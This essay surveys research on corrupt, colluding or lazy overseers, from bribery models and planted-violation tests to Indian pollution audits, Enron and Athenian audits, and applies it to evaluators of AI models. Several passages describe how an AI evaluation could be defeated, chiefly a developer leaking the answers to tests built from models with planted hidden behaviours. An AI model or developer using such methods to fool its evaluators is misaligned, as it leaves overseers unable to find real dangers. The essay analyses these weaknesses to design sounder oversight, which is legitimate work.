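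Officials may also behave well now because they hope to steal later. Olken recounts that Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar found this in an Indian public works programme. When one type of project became more lucrative for corrupt officials, they stole less from another type, apparently because they had more to lose if caught.

### Why a job offer defeats the premium

Now suppose the overseer earns $300,000, could earn $200,000 in an ordinary job, and thinks the company she oversees might hire her for $1 million if she stays on good terms with it. She has not discussed this with anyone. Going easy on the company in the hope of getting that job has the same effect as taking a bribe, but two terms of the Becker–Stigler condition change.

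First, *p* falls almost to zero, because accepting a job is normally legal and nobody can prove that an unspoken hope of one influenced a report. If *p* is zero, the left side of the condition is zero at any wage, so no premium is large enough. Second, dismissal stops being a punishment if the company would hire her anyway, because her next-best wage *v* is then $1 million and her premium is minus $700,000. If the public outbid the company, the company could raise its offer.

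A prospective job corrupts an overseer only if leniency makes the offer more likely. Some companies might prefer to hire the inspector who found the most faults, in which case ambition would make her stricter. Her current employer can pay her a wage premium but cannot control whether she expects leniency or strictness to be rewarded. Restricting which jobs she can take later addresses the problem more directly, and it is easier to enforce because a new employer is easier to observe than a motive.

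### Why collusion limits what a report can do

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the economist Jean Tirole asked what happens when overseers can make side deals with the people they watch. His model has three levels. A principal wants something done, an agent does it and knows more about the work than the principal, and a supervisor sometimes finds evidence of what the agent knows. The supervisor can hide this evidence but cannot forge it.

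For example, a city hires a contractor to clear a site. The work costs $6 million if the ground is soft and $10 million if it is rocky, and only the contractor knows which. To be sure the site is cleared, the city must offer $10 million, so the contractor keeps $4 million if the ground is soft. The city therefore hires a surveyor and plans to pay the contractor only $6 million if the surveyor proves that the ground is soft. That proof would cost the contractor $4 million, so he would pay the surveyor up to $4 million to hide it.

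The city can prevent the deal by giving the surveyor a reward at least as large as any bribe he could get. If the contractor can pass him the full $4 million, the reward must be $4 million too, and the city saves nothing by employing him. Side deals usually waste some money, because the parties have to hide it or disguise it as something else. The city can save only the amount that would be wasted. If half would be lost this way, a $2 million reward is enough and the city saves the other $2 million.

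The city could also prevent the deal by making less money depend on the report. It could clear only half of the site whenever the contractor claims that the ground is rocky. He would then gain only about $2 million by lying, so he would pay less for the surveyor's silence. But if the ground really is rocky, the city gets only half a site. The threat of collusion therefore limits how a supervisor's reports can be used. If an evaluator's finding could by itself block the release of an AI model worth billions, the developer would gain billions from the evaluator's silence. If the finding only led to a second review, the developer would have less reason to suppress it, but it would also stop fewer dangerous releases.

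Tirole assumed that people keep corrupt bargains even though no court will enforce them. This is too pessimistic for strangers, who may cheat each other, but reasonable for people who deal with each other for years. He also assumed that a supervisor cannot forge evidence, which is optimistic, because a supervisor who can forge it can also extort money from innocent people.

Fear of retaliation creates a similar limit. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) study an agent who threatens to retaliate against a monitor. The more closely the principal's actions follow the monitor's reports, the more easily the agent can tell that the monitor has spoken. A principal may therefore do better by sometimes investigating without a report and sometimes ignoring one, which protects the monitor but wastes some of the information.

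### Side deals all the way along the chain

Strulovici asked whether adding more levels would help if every guardian could make a deal with the one before. In his model, the first person decides whether to commit a crime. A guardian can pay to investigate, and may then accuse him or find nothing. If the guardian accuses him, a second guardian can investigate whether the accusation was honest, a third can investigate the second, and so on without end. None of them has an ethical motive, and investigations sometimes fail.

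The reward for reporting must be at least as large as the fine the guilty person would escape, or a guardian could gain by selling his silence. But a large reward tempts him to accuse people without investigating, so he must face a large fine for doing that. The next guardian's reward must then be at least as large as this new fine, which requires an even larger fine for her, and the amounts keep rising with each level. Suppose an investigation costs $10,000 and succeeds half the time, and nobody can pay a reward above $100,000. Under Strulovici's formula, rewards would grow by at least roughly 5% at each level and pass the limit after about 45 levels, even if they started as low as $10,000.

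The last guardian in the chain has no reason to investigate honestly. The guardian before him can foresee this, so he has no reason to either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier guardian, back to the first. Under these assumptions, Strulovici's answer to who will guard the guardians is "no one". He concludes that institutions need some people who behave ethically, which is close to what Hurwicz said about intervenors.

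A real chain of overseers stops after a few levels, with somebody whom no one checks. The unravelling could start from there, even though nobody builds a chain of 45 overseers and real people do not reason that far ahead. Strulovici notes that having two or more guardians at each level may make collusion harder, though they would then have to agree on their findings. When he lets later guardians investigate those who report nothing, as a real audit would, he must also assume that investigations succeed less than half the time, so his argument is weaker where wrongdoing is easy to uncover.

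### Testing the monitor with planted violations

A guardian may also just be lazy. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010) gives the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to check each night whether the money in the till matches the bills. Only Bob will know what he finds. If Ann pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, he will make that report without counting. If she pays him a flat wage, he has no reason to lie, but he also has no reason to count.

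Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take some money from the till herself on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob can't know which answer will earn his wage unless he counts the money.

The size of the payments depends on how often Ann tests Bob. Suppose Bob values the effort of counting at $100, and Ann tests him by taking money on 5% of nights. She could pay him $105 for a correct report on an ordinary night and $2,000 for catching a planted shortage. If he always counts, he earns about $200 a night on average, less $100 of effort. If he never counts and always gives the same answer, he averages about $100 whichever answer he chooses. Both choices leave him with about $100, so slightly higher payments would make counting worthwhile. If Ann tests him on only one night in a thousand, the payment for catching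 a shortage rises to $100,000, and Rahman acknowledges that real employers may be unable to pay such large rewards.

He also shows why nobody needs to monitor Bob in every respect. If a shortcut would ever change the pattern of Bob's reports, Ann can design a test that exposes it and pay him accordingly. If it would never change that pattern, whatever the state of the till, it detects missing money as well as a full count does, so Ann has no reason to prevent it. The same applies to any shortcut within that shortcut, so the regress stops as long as Bob has a finite number of options.

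Organisations already use such tests. Rahman mentions that airport security managers in the United States add images of bombs to baggage inspectors' screens. Police investigators in Oakland and New York dropped wallets containing marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand them in. The method is appealing for overseers of AI because it tests competence as well as honesty. Someone could train a model to have a hidden dangerous behaviour, include it among the models an evaluator examines, and see whether the evaluator finds the behaviour.

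The difficulty is keeping the test secret. In Rahman's formal example, an employer sometimes secretly tells a worker, Friday, to shirk in order to test his monitor, Robinson. Friday could tell Robinson what his instructions were, and Rahman concedes that with only these two people, nothing can prevent Robinson from buying that information. An AI evaluator could be in a similar position. A government that wanted to plant a flawed model would probably need the developer's help to make it. The developer would then know the answer to the test and could share it with the evaluator, who could pass every planted test while staying silent about flaws in the developer's real products.

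Rahman's method also depends on an honest principal. If Ann takes money from the till and then denies it, she can avoid paying Bob. Rahman assumes that she commits to the contract and that the instructions behind each test can be verified later. In practice, somebody would have to seal a record of the planted flaws before the evaluation began.

### When nobody can prove what happened

The chance of punishment in the Becker–Stigler condition, *p*, is the product of several chances. Somebody must look, find something, prove that it was misconduct and act on the proof. If each of the first three steps has a 50% chance and action is certain, *p* is 12.5%. More inspections raise only the chance that somebody looks.

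Olken tested this in an experiment on village road projects in Indonesia. Officials told some villages in advance that government auditors would definitely inspect them, when the usual chance was about 4%. To measure theft, independent engineers dug samples from the finished roads and compared what the villages had spent with what they had reported. The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending substantially, from about 28% to 19%, but did not eliminate it. The auditors seem to have done at least part of their job, since their scores partly matched the engineers'. They reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly missing receipts and improper tendering, which are suspicious but do not prove theft.

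The audits also increased nepotism. Relatives of project heads became more likely to get paid work on the roads, and the auditors were not checking who worked there. *Corruption in Developing Countries* (Olken and Pande, 2012) similarly finds that corruption responds to incentives, but that the effects of reforms often fade as officials find other methods.

Proof is likely to be harder to obtain for AI evaluations than for roads. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, and a year later somebody gets it to do so. The evaluator may have hidden the result, skipped the test, or searched honestly and missed it. Dismissing evaluators whenever they turn out to be wrong would avoid having to prove which of these happened. But it would also punish honest mistakes, and evaluators could protect themselves by issuing warnings about every model. If a company withholds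 a model because of a false warning, the evaluator may never be found out.

AI evaluation has one advantage over many other kinds of inspection, because a model can be preserved exactly. If the developer keeps a copy of each model and the evaluator keeps complete records of its tests, a later investigator can repeat the work and see whether a competent evaluator would have found the problem. This would raise the chance of detection for every overseer in the chain, provided the developer cannot alter the copy and the investigator has a right to use it.

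## What happens when overseers own a stake in, or are paid by, those they oversee?

An overseer with a financial stake in the body it oversees has a reason to be lenient, even without a bribe. The stake may be property, such as shares, or income, such as an audit fee. Modern law, somewhat like Plato, forbids overseers to own certain things. It is less strict about income, and in most industries companies still choose and pay their own auditors. A randomised trial in India tested what happens when they don't.

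### Modern versions of the property ban

US law generally lets officials own assets but restricts what they may work on. Section 208 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* makes it a crime for an executive-branch official to take a substantial personal part in a "particular matter", such as a contract or an investigation, in which he knows he has a financial interest. The law counts the interests of his spouse, minor children and business partners as his own, along with those of any organisation he serves and anyone with whom he is negotiating about a job. Plato, by contrast, abolished the guardians' families. Prosecutors don't have to show that the interest changed the official's decision.

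The law has exemptions. The person who appointed the official can give permission in advance if the official's interest is too small to matter. A member of an advisory committee can take part if the government's need for her services outweighs her conflict of interest. That exemption helps when the people who know most about an industry own part of it.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the US, is stricter with its own staff. The FDA's *Fact Sheet* on prohibited interests bars employees, their spouses and their minor children from holding shares in any "significantly regulated organization", generally one that makes at least a tenth of its sales from products the agency regulates. The FDA's *CDER Hiring Fact Sheet for Prospective Employees 2023* (2023) explains that fluoride toothpaste, antiperspirants and sunscreens all count as drugs, so the ban can cover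 companies that recruits may not expect. Employees may still own diversified funds, and some junior staff may keep holdings worth less than $15,000.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, adopted a broader ban after a scandal in 2021. Three senior officials faced questions about trades they had made in 2020, while the Fed was trying to rescue the economy (MLex, *US Fed's FOMC formally adopts new insider-trading rules for senior officials*, 2022). Two of them, Robert Kaplan of the Dallas Fed and Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed, stepped down (Reg Report, *Fed moves to clamp down on investing, trading activity by its policymakers*, 2021). The Fed's inspector general later found that neither man had broken the law or the rules then in force, but that their trading could create the appearance of a conflict of interest.

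When the Federal Reserve (2021) announced new trading rules that October, its chair, Jerome Powell, said they would assure the public of officials' "single-minded focus on the public mission". The final rules, set out in the Federal Reserve's *FOMC formally adopts comprehensive new rules for investment and trading activity* (2022), bar senior officials from buying individual shares or holding individual bonds, cryptocurrencies or commodities. Officials must give 45 days' notice of any trade, get approval for it, and keep what they buy for at least a year. The same rules apply to their spouses and minor children.

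The more an overseer can affect, the more property a ban has to cover. An FDA reviewer can affect a drug company's share price but not a railway's, so she is allowed to own shares in the railway. The Fed's decisions on interest rates can affect almost every price, so banning its officials from owning shares in particular companies can't remove the conflict. Plato's guardians had power over the whole city, and he denied them nearly all private property. Fed officials, by contrast, are allowed to own funds that invest across the whole market, so they gain when share prices rise generally.

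These bans rely heavily on officials reporting their own trades. Adriana Kugler, a Fed governor who stepped down in August 2025, disclosed more than a dozen trades in individual shares during 2024. Several fell in the blackout periods around interest-rate meetings, when officials may not trade. Veiga (2025), in *Now that she's retired from the Fed*, reports that the trades broke the Fed's rules. He adds that, according to the government's ethics office, her spouse made some of them without her knowledge and without intending to break any rule. Fortune (2025) reported that the Fed's inspector general opened an investigation. A trade that Kugler didn't know about cannot have influenced her vote, but outsiders cannot confirm what she knew. ICBA's *Fed strengthens investing standards on senior officials* (2024) reports that the Fed announced in 2024 that it would require some staff to submit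 transaction statements so that it could check their disclosures.

Prosecutions under section 208 are rare. *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, from the federal prosecution tracker TRAC, lists two for part of fiscal year 2026. That could mean officials mostly obey the law, or that few breaches come to light.

### Divestment, recusal, blind trusts and disclosure

Suppose a reviewer owns $200,000 of shares in a company whose drug she is about to assess. She could sell the shares, recuse herself, put the shares in a blind trust, or keep them and disclose them publicly.

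Selling the asset, or divestment, removes the interest completely. It can be expensive for the official, so the US government lets some officials who sell on its orders postpone the tax on their gains if they reinvest in government bonds or diversified funds. FDA employees who bought shares that the agency had already prohibited don't get this relief, and they can't comply by giving the shares to a spouse. Divestment can't remove interests that aren't for sale, such as friendships, and it may be impossible for shares in a private company if there is no buyer.

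A reviewer who recuses herself, or steps aside, from a case can keep her shares, but the public loses her expertise on that case, and the decision passes to colleagues who may know what result she would like. Recusal suits an official with a conflict of interest in one of many cases. It is useless for an overseer whose only task is to watch one company, because she would have nothing left to do.

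In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages an official's investments and doesn't tell her what he buys or sells. At first she still knows what the trust holds, because she put it there. US rules therefore treat her as having an interest in the original shares until the trustee reports that he has sold them or that they have become nearly worthless. A blind trust protects against bias only after the trustee has sold those shares, so it works much like a delayed divestment.

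Disclosure leaves the interest in place and relies on other people to allow for it. It is probably popular partly because it is cheap and nobody has to give anything up. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, observe that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest include disclosure or consist only of it.

### Does disclosure backfire?

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make an adviser more biased. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) suggested two reasons in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. An adviser who expects people to discount her advice may exaggerate to make up for it. She may also feel less guilty about misleading people who have been warned, an effect the paper calls moral licensing.

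*The Dirt on Coming Clean* reports an experiment with jars of coins, which Cain also describes in a dissertation of the same name. It involved 147 students. Some, the estimators, guessed how much money was in each of six jars and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The other students, the advisers, could examine the jars closely and gave the estimators written advice. The experimenters paid some advisers for how accurate the estimators' guesses were and others for how high they were. For some of the advisers paid for high guesses, the experimenters disclosed this conflict in large bold type under the advice.

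The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers suggested an average of $16.48 when they gained from accuracy, $20.16 when they had an undisclosed conflict, and $24.16 when the conflict was disclosed. People tend to underestimate coins in jars, so a better measure of dishonesty is how far advisers' suggestions exceeded their own private estimates. That gap was $3.32 when the conflict was undisclosed and more than $7 when it was disclosed.

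People receiving advice often don't know how to correct for the adviser's bias. In another experiment, Cain and Moore gave 112 students a misleading figure before asking them about topics such as the population of the United States. Some of the students learned that the figure came from a person trying to push their answers up or down. These warnings had no significant effect, and the misleading figures still pulled the answers towards them.

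It is less certain that disclosure leaves people worse off overall. In 2019 Sunita Sah successfully replicated a later version of the coin experiment, from Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Like them, she found little or no sign that disclosure made people's estimates higher or less accurate. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein did find harm when 97 advisers helped strangers guess the number of filled dots in a grid. The strangers' guesses were too high by an average of 100 dots with disclosure and 14 without it.

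Sah and Loewenstein then got the opposite result by letting advisers choose between a payment scheme with a conflict of interest and one without. When advisers knew they would have to disclose their choice, 33% accepted the conflict, compared with 63% when the choice stayed secret. With disclosure, the average advice was 8 dots too high instead of 62, and 35% of the strangers guessed correctly instead of 14%. Most advisers who refused the conflict gave an ethical reason. Disclosure therefore seems to work mainly by making people reluctant to accept conflicts they would have to disclose. It can't work this way for an auditor who can earn a living only from the companies she audits.

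Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reviews studies of laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public. Doctors in Massachusetts prescribed less of several types of drug after such a law. But a 2012 federal law had little effect on average payments, and companies ended up paying more money to fewer doctors.

In the experiments, only strangers who had to make a guess could use a disclosure. An ethics office, by contrast, can respond to a disclosure by punishing the official or ordering her to sell her stake. Kugler's disclosures served as evidence of a breach, whether or not the public knew how to adjust for them.

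### Auditors paid by the factories they inspect

Section 209 of the same US criminal code makes it an offence for an outsider to pay a federal official for doing government work. A drug company that topped up a reviewer's salary would commit a crime, and so would the reviewer. Private auditors, by contrast, are usually paid by those they audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. In 2009 the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, sought out researchers to help it try a different arrangement.

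From 1996, a court order required Gujarat's more polluting factories to submit a pollution audit every year. Each factory chose and paid a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the factory's water and air pollution, and report to the factory and the regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify a firm for false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

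Nobody involved trusted the reports. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but proper sampling at a textile plant, the most common type of factory, would have cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping some of the measurements. The regulator only skimmed the reports because it assumed they were false.

The trial covered all 473 factories that qualified for these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 factories to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

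- Random assignment: the researchers drew lots to decide which auditor each factory had to use, so a factory could not shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund: auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from money raised for the study, enough to pay for the sampling and leave a small profit.
- Back-checks: staff from engineering colleges made surprise visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. These colleges never audited factories of this type themselves, so they were not competing for the work.
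- Pay for accuracy: in the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter got 40,000, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to factories under the old system. Auditors did not expect these visits, and their pay did not depend on them. For both systems, the researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what the colleges measured at the same factories soon afterwards.

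The clearest evidence came from measurements of soot and dust from boilers. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors reported readings in a narrow band just below the limit for 73% of factories, which satisfied the law without looking suspiciously low.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
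| Auditors' soot and dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | about 5% |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported far more soot and dust readings just below the limit than the back-checks found.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one. This is the strongest evidence that auditors misreported under the old system, rather than honestly measuring factories that had cleaned up for the day. It also shows that the trial didn't simply attract more honest auditors. Factories could have cleaned up for audits, since they knew when auditors were coming but not when back-checkers were. But cleaning up should have affected both groups of factories, and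 it would not explain why so many readings fell just under the limit or why audits cost less than the sampling they required.

Factories cut pollution in response to the better reports. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because waste water was cleaner. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Air pollution changed little, and that change could have been chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system explain part of the overall difference. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the highest readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

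Honest audits changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear, made nearly all of the reductions, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The regulator issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

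### What the trial cannot separate

Every factory under the new system got the whole package, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed. There were too few factories to test the parts separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that some would fail alone. If factories could still choose their auditors, a firm would still win business by being known as lenient, whatever the back-checks found. If nobody checked, auditors could keep the higher fee and go on inventing numbers. If auditors were assigned at random but factories still paid too little, auditors couldn't afford to take the samples. The Becker–Stigler condition multiplies the chance of detection, which back-checks raise, by what the auditor would lose, which a better fee raises.

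The trial offers some clues about the separate effects. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation under the new system but not under the old one. This suggests that the bonus mattered, although something else could have changed that month. Auditors also became more accurate at factories under the old system after a surprise back-check at one of them. The trial doesn't isolate the effect of who pays the auditors, which critics of paid auditors usually care about most.

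The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300. The state was convinced enough to adopt random assignment in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials can influence who audits whom, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Factories now pay a fixed price for audits. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the state's guidelines also require someone to double-check auditors' work.

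### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the grades, but since the 1970s the bonds' sellers have mostly paid. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and needed the top grade, triple-A, to sell them widely. A bank that disliked one agency's grade could try another agency.

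The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, reported in 2011 that Moody's had rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities triple-A between 2000 and 2007. Agencies later downgraded 83% of those Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006.

Those figures show that the ratings were badly wrong, but they don't explain why. Agencies also relied on models that underestimated how far house prices could fall, and an incompetent rater with no financial incentive would have made the same mistake. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that come closer to isolating the effect of money. John Griffin and Dragon Tang studied a single agency and found that the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with clients. The gap between the two teams predicted later downgrades. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared the ratings that a seller-paid agency and an investor-paid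 agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the seller-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the rating agencies to agree to take payment up front. This made it harder for a bank to withhold the fee when it disliked the rating. But the bank could still choose a different agency next time.

### Enron and the ban on consulting for audit clients

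Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting and tax advice. Cain notes that many accounting firms by then earned more from consulting than from auditing.

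A company that also buys consulting from its auditor can punish the auditor discreetly. Shareholders will ask questions if the company dismisses its auditor, but few will notice if it gives next year's consulting contract to another firm.

Disclosure did not help much. A rule introduced in 2000 made companies publish what they paid their auditors, and Enron's figures were public months before it collapsed. Stock analysts also had conflicts of interest. Many worked for investment banks that wanted Enron's business, and Enron had paid such banks $323 million in underwriting fees since 1986. Cain recounts that 11 of the 16 analysts who followed Enron still recommended buying its shares less than a month before it filed for bankruptcy.

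Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which bans auditors of public companies from selling their audit clients certain other services, including bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems, valuing assets and internal auditing. Auditors may still give tax advice if the client's audit committee, a group of independent directors, approves it in advance. Under these rules Andersen would have lost much of the $27 million, but it would still have had a $25 million audit fee to protect.

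It is also unclear how often consulting fees corrupt audits. Mark DeFond and two colleagues found in 2002 that auditors who earned more from non-audit services were no less willing to warn that a client might fail. Enron's auditor was well paid and failed disastrously, but that single case can't show that the consulting money was the cause.

### Does reputation keep paid auditors honest?

Defenders of letting companies pay their own auditors reply that auditors have more to lose than any one client can pay them. Companies buy audits because investors believe them, so no company would hire an auditor known for lying. Enron supplied about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of more than $9 billion, so by this argument it would have been irrational for Andersen to risk the whole firm for Enron.

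Yet Andersen did risk its survival, and by the end of 2002 it had stopped auditing public companies. One explanation is that the firm and its staff had different interests. Enron provided a tiny part of Andersen's income, but the career of a partner who worked mainly on its account could depend on it. Concern for the firm's reputation restrains such a partner only if somebody else in the firm can see what he is doing and overrule him.

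Auditors can also have two reputations. Investors and regulators want accuracy, but the client hires the auditor and may prefer leniency. Factories in Gujarat could look for auditors known for favourable reports, and the regulator didn't read the reports closely enough to punish those auditors. Duflo and colleagues still found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. This gives some support to the reply that reputation rewards accuracy, but 29% of readings under the same system were false.

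They accept that reputation should work better in markets with a few large firms, which have more to protect. Credit rating was such a market, with three dominant agencies that had built their reputations over decades, and it still failed. Bad ratings took years to show, and by then the people who issued them had collected their bonuses. Many investors also had to use the agencies' ratings because financial regulations referred to them, so they could not stop using them when they lost confidence in the agencies.

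Reputation works best when mistakes become visible quickly, outsiders can tell who made them, and the people who rely on the report can choose a different auditor. A back-check helps with the first two conditions by exposing a false reading within days instead of years, but the people who rely on the report still can't switch auditors as long as the audited company chooses the auditor.

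## Do short terms, rotation and limits on later jobs keep overseers honest?

Short terms and rotation make some kinds of bribery harder, because many corrupt deals depend on the same two people expecting to meet again. But they also remove overseers who have learned the job, and they can't stop an overseer from hoping to work later for the company she oversees. Limits on later jobs address that hope more directly, though researchers disagree about how often it corrupts overseers.

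### Scrutiny, lot and audit in Athens

*The Athenian Constitution*, written by Aristotle or possibly one of his pupils, describes how Athens filled its public offices in the fourth century BCE. The Athenians chose most officials by lot (sortition) for one-year terms. A man could hold a civilian post only once in his life, except that he could serve two terms on the Council, the body of 500 that prepared business for the citizens' assembly. For jobs that needed skill, the Athenians held elections instead. They elected their generals and some financial officials, and could re-elect a good general as often as they liked.

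Before taking office, the nine archons, who were senior magistrates chosen by lot, had to pass a scrutiny by the Council and then by a court. Each man had to say who his parents and grandfathers were, whether he treated his parents well, and whether he had paid his taxes and done his military service. Then anyone could accuse him. At one time, if nobody did, a single person cast the vote. Aristotle explains that all the jurors later had to vote, so that they could still reject a dishonest candidate who had got rid of his accusers. The new archons swore to take no presents in connection with their duties, and to dedicate a golden statue if they did.

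At the end of the year, everyone who had held office gave his accounts to ten auditors, whom the city also chose by lot. The auditors took suspects to court, and Aristotle reports that a man convicted of embezzlement or taking bribes had to pay ten times the sum involved. For three days after an official passed this audit, any citizen could still charge him by writing the accusation and a proposed penalty on a whitened tablet.

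Choosing officials by lot made it pointless to bribe whoever made appointments, and it stopped factions from placing their friends in office. The one-year term limited how much harm a bad official could do and how many favours he could sell. The scrutiny excluded some people with a bad record, and the audit gave officials a reason to behave until the end of their term.

Without the audit, short terms might have made corruption worse, because they shrink the wage premium that an overseer would lose if caught. A premium of $20,000 a year adds up to $200,000 over ten years, but an overseer with one year left has only $20,000 to lose. A tenfold penalty doesn't depend on the time left in office. An official who takes a bribe *b* and must repay 10*b* if convicted will lose on average whenever his chance of conviction exceeds one in ten, however large the bribe. The penalty is weaker if he can't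 pay it, and someone who took $5 million would need $50 million.

Selection by lot could also be corrupted. The Athenians filled some posts by drawing lots within the demes, the local districts, but the demes "used to sell the elections". The city then moved most of these draws to the much larger tribes. A lottery therefore needs oversight too, although a public draw is easier to watch than a private appointment.

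The scrutiny did not test whether a man could do the job. Competence mattered less for inspecting roads, where he had several colleagues to help, than for commanding an army, and the Athenians elected their generals. Judging whether an AI model is dangerous is probably more like commanding an army in this respect.

### Venice and imperial China

The doge, Venice's head of state, served for life, so Venetians could not rely on short terms to control him. They concentrated on how he came to office and what happened after his death. From 1268 the election worked as follows:

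1. Members of the Great Council, the assembly of nobles, drew lots to choose 30 of their number, and another draw cut the 30 to 9.
2. The 9 elected 40 men, and a draw cut them to 12.
3. The 12 elected 25, and a draw cut them to 9.
4. The 9 elected 45, and a draw cut them to 11.
5. The 11 elected 41, who chose the doge by at least 25 votes.

A rich family could not know in advance which nobles to bribe, because each draw might remove the ones it had paid. The votes between the draws let electors pick people they thought capable, which a pure lottery would not have allowed. But only nobles took part, so the procedure was much better at protecting nobles from one another than at protecting the rest of the population.

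From the early sixteenth century, three inquisitors examined each Venetian doge's conduct after he died and could make his heirs pay for his misconduct. This gave a doge who cared about his children a reason to behave well, even though he himself could not be punished after death. Plato, by contrast, had wanted to abolish guardians' families.

In imperial China, the main worry was an official's loyalty to his relatives and neighbours. The Qing dynasty, which ruled from the seventeenth century to the early twentieth, had a rule of avoidance. According to a Columbia University teaching site, an official could not serve in his home province or a neighbouring one, and usually moved to a new post after three years. This kept him away from old ties and gave him little time to form new ones.

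The rule left magistrates with less local knowledge. By the end of the dynasty, one magistrate and his office could be responsible for as many as 300,000 people in a place he had only recently come to know. He depended on lower functionaries to whom the rule did not apply. Brown (2025), in *Bureaucracy from the Bottom Up*, notes that they often outlasted the magistrate and knew the local dialects, customs and power relations. Some abused their position. In 1903 an official in Sichuan complained that the government's own diviners were extorting fees from local fortune-tellers, often at more than ten times the legal amount. Rotating the person in charge can leave much of the power with staff who are not rotated.

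Evidence from modern China suggests that the rule's makers were right to worry about home ties. *Hometown Ties and the Quality of Government Monitoring* (Chu, Fisman and colleagues, 2021) examines government audits of 277 Chinese cities from 2006 to 2016. Each province's chief auditor changes often, so the researchers could compare audits of the same city under different chiefs. Audits found 38% less questionable money when the chief auditor came from that city.

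Hometown auditors seem to have found less because they were lenient, not because local officials stole less. If officials had stolen less because they knew how well informed a hometown auditor was, the gap should have been smaller in his first year, when he was reviewing projects they had planned before they knew he was coming. But it was just as large. The gap also shrank by nearly half in years when a city's mayor or party secretary left office and a powerful party department supervised the audit. State-owned companies also manipulated their earnings more under a hometown auditor, which they would be unlikely to do if they feared him.

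### Rotation in a bribery experiment

In the late 1990s the German government decided to rotate staff in posts at risk of corruption. In *Staff Rotation* (1999), the economist Klaus Abbink tested the idea in a laboratory by having students play a game in pairs for 30 rounds. One played a firm and the other an official, but the instructions never mentioned bribery. The firm could offer the official up to 9 talers, an invented currency, and the official received three times any amount she accepted. She then chose between an honest decision and one that gave the firm 20 talers more, cost her 6, and took 3 from each of the 16 other players. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings.

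If the firm offers 6 talers and the official accepts and does the favour, each ends the round with 48 talers, compared with 36 without a bribe. But she can do better by taking the money and deciding honestly, which leaves her with 54 and the firm with 28. The deal therefore depends on the firm trusting her. An official who will meet the same firm next round has a reason to keep her side of the bargain, because the firm may pay her again.

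Abbink compared 18 fixed pairs with 54 students whose partners changed at random. Rotation reduced the average bribe from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and the share of harmful decisions from 43.3% to 14.3%. Firms offered less, and officials who accepted a bribe were less likely to return the favour.

Later experiments support the second effect better than the first. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) found that rotation did not change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* reports that officials in both countries returned favours less often when they dealt with strangers.

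These games leave out much of what happens in real agencies. Officials in the games could not ask a colleague whether a firm kept its promises. In a small industry, people know each other's reputations, so a firm could carry on the same arrangement with each new inspector. Abbink's officials also had no job to learn, and he points out that his results cannot show how much extra training rotation requires or how much experience it loses.

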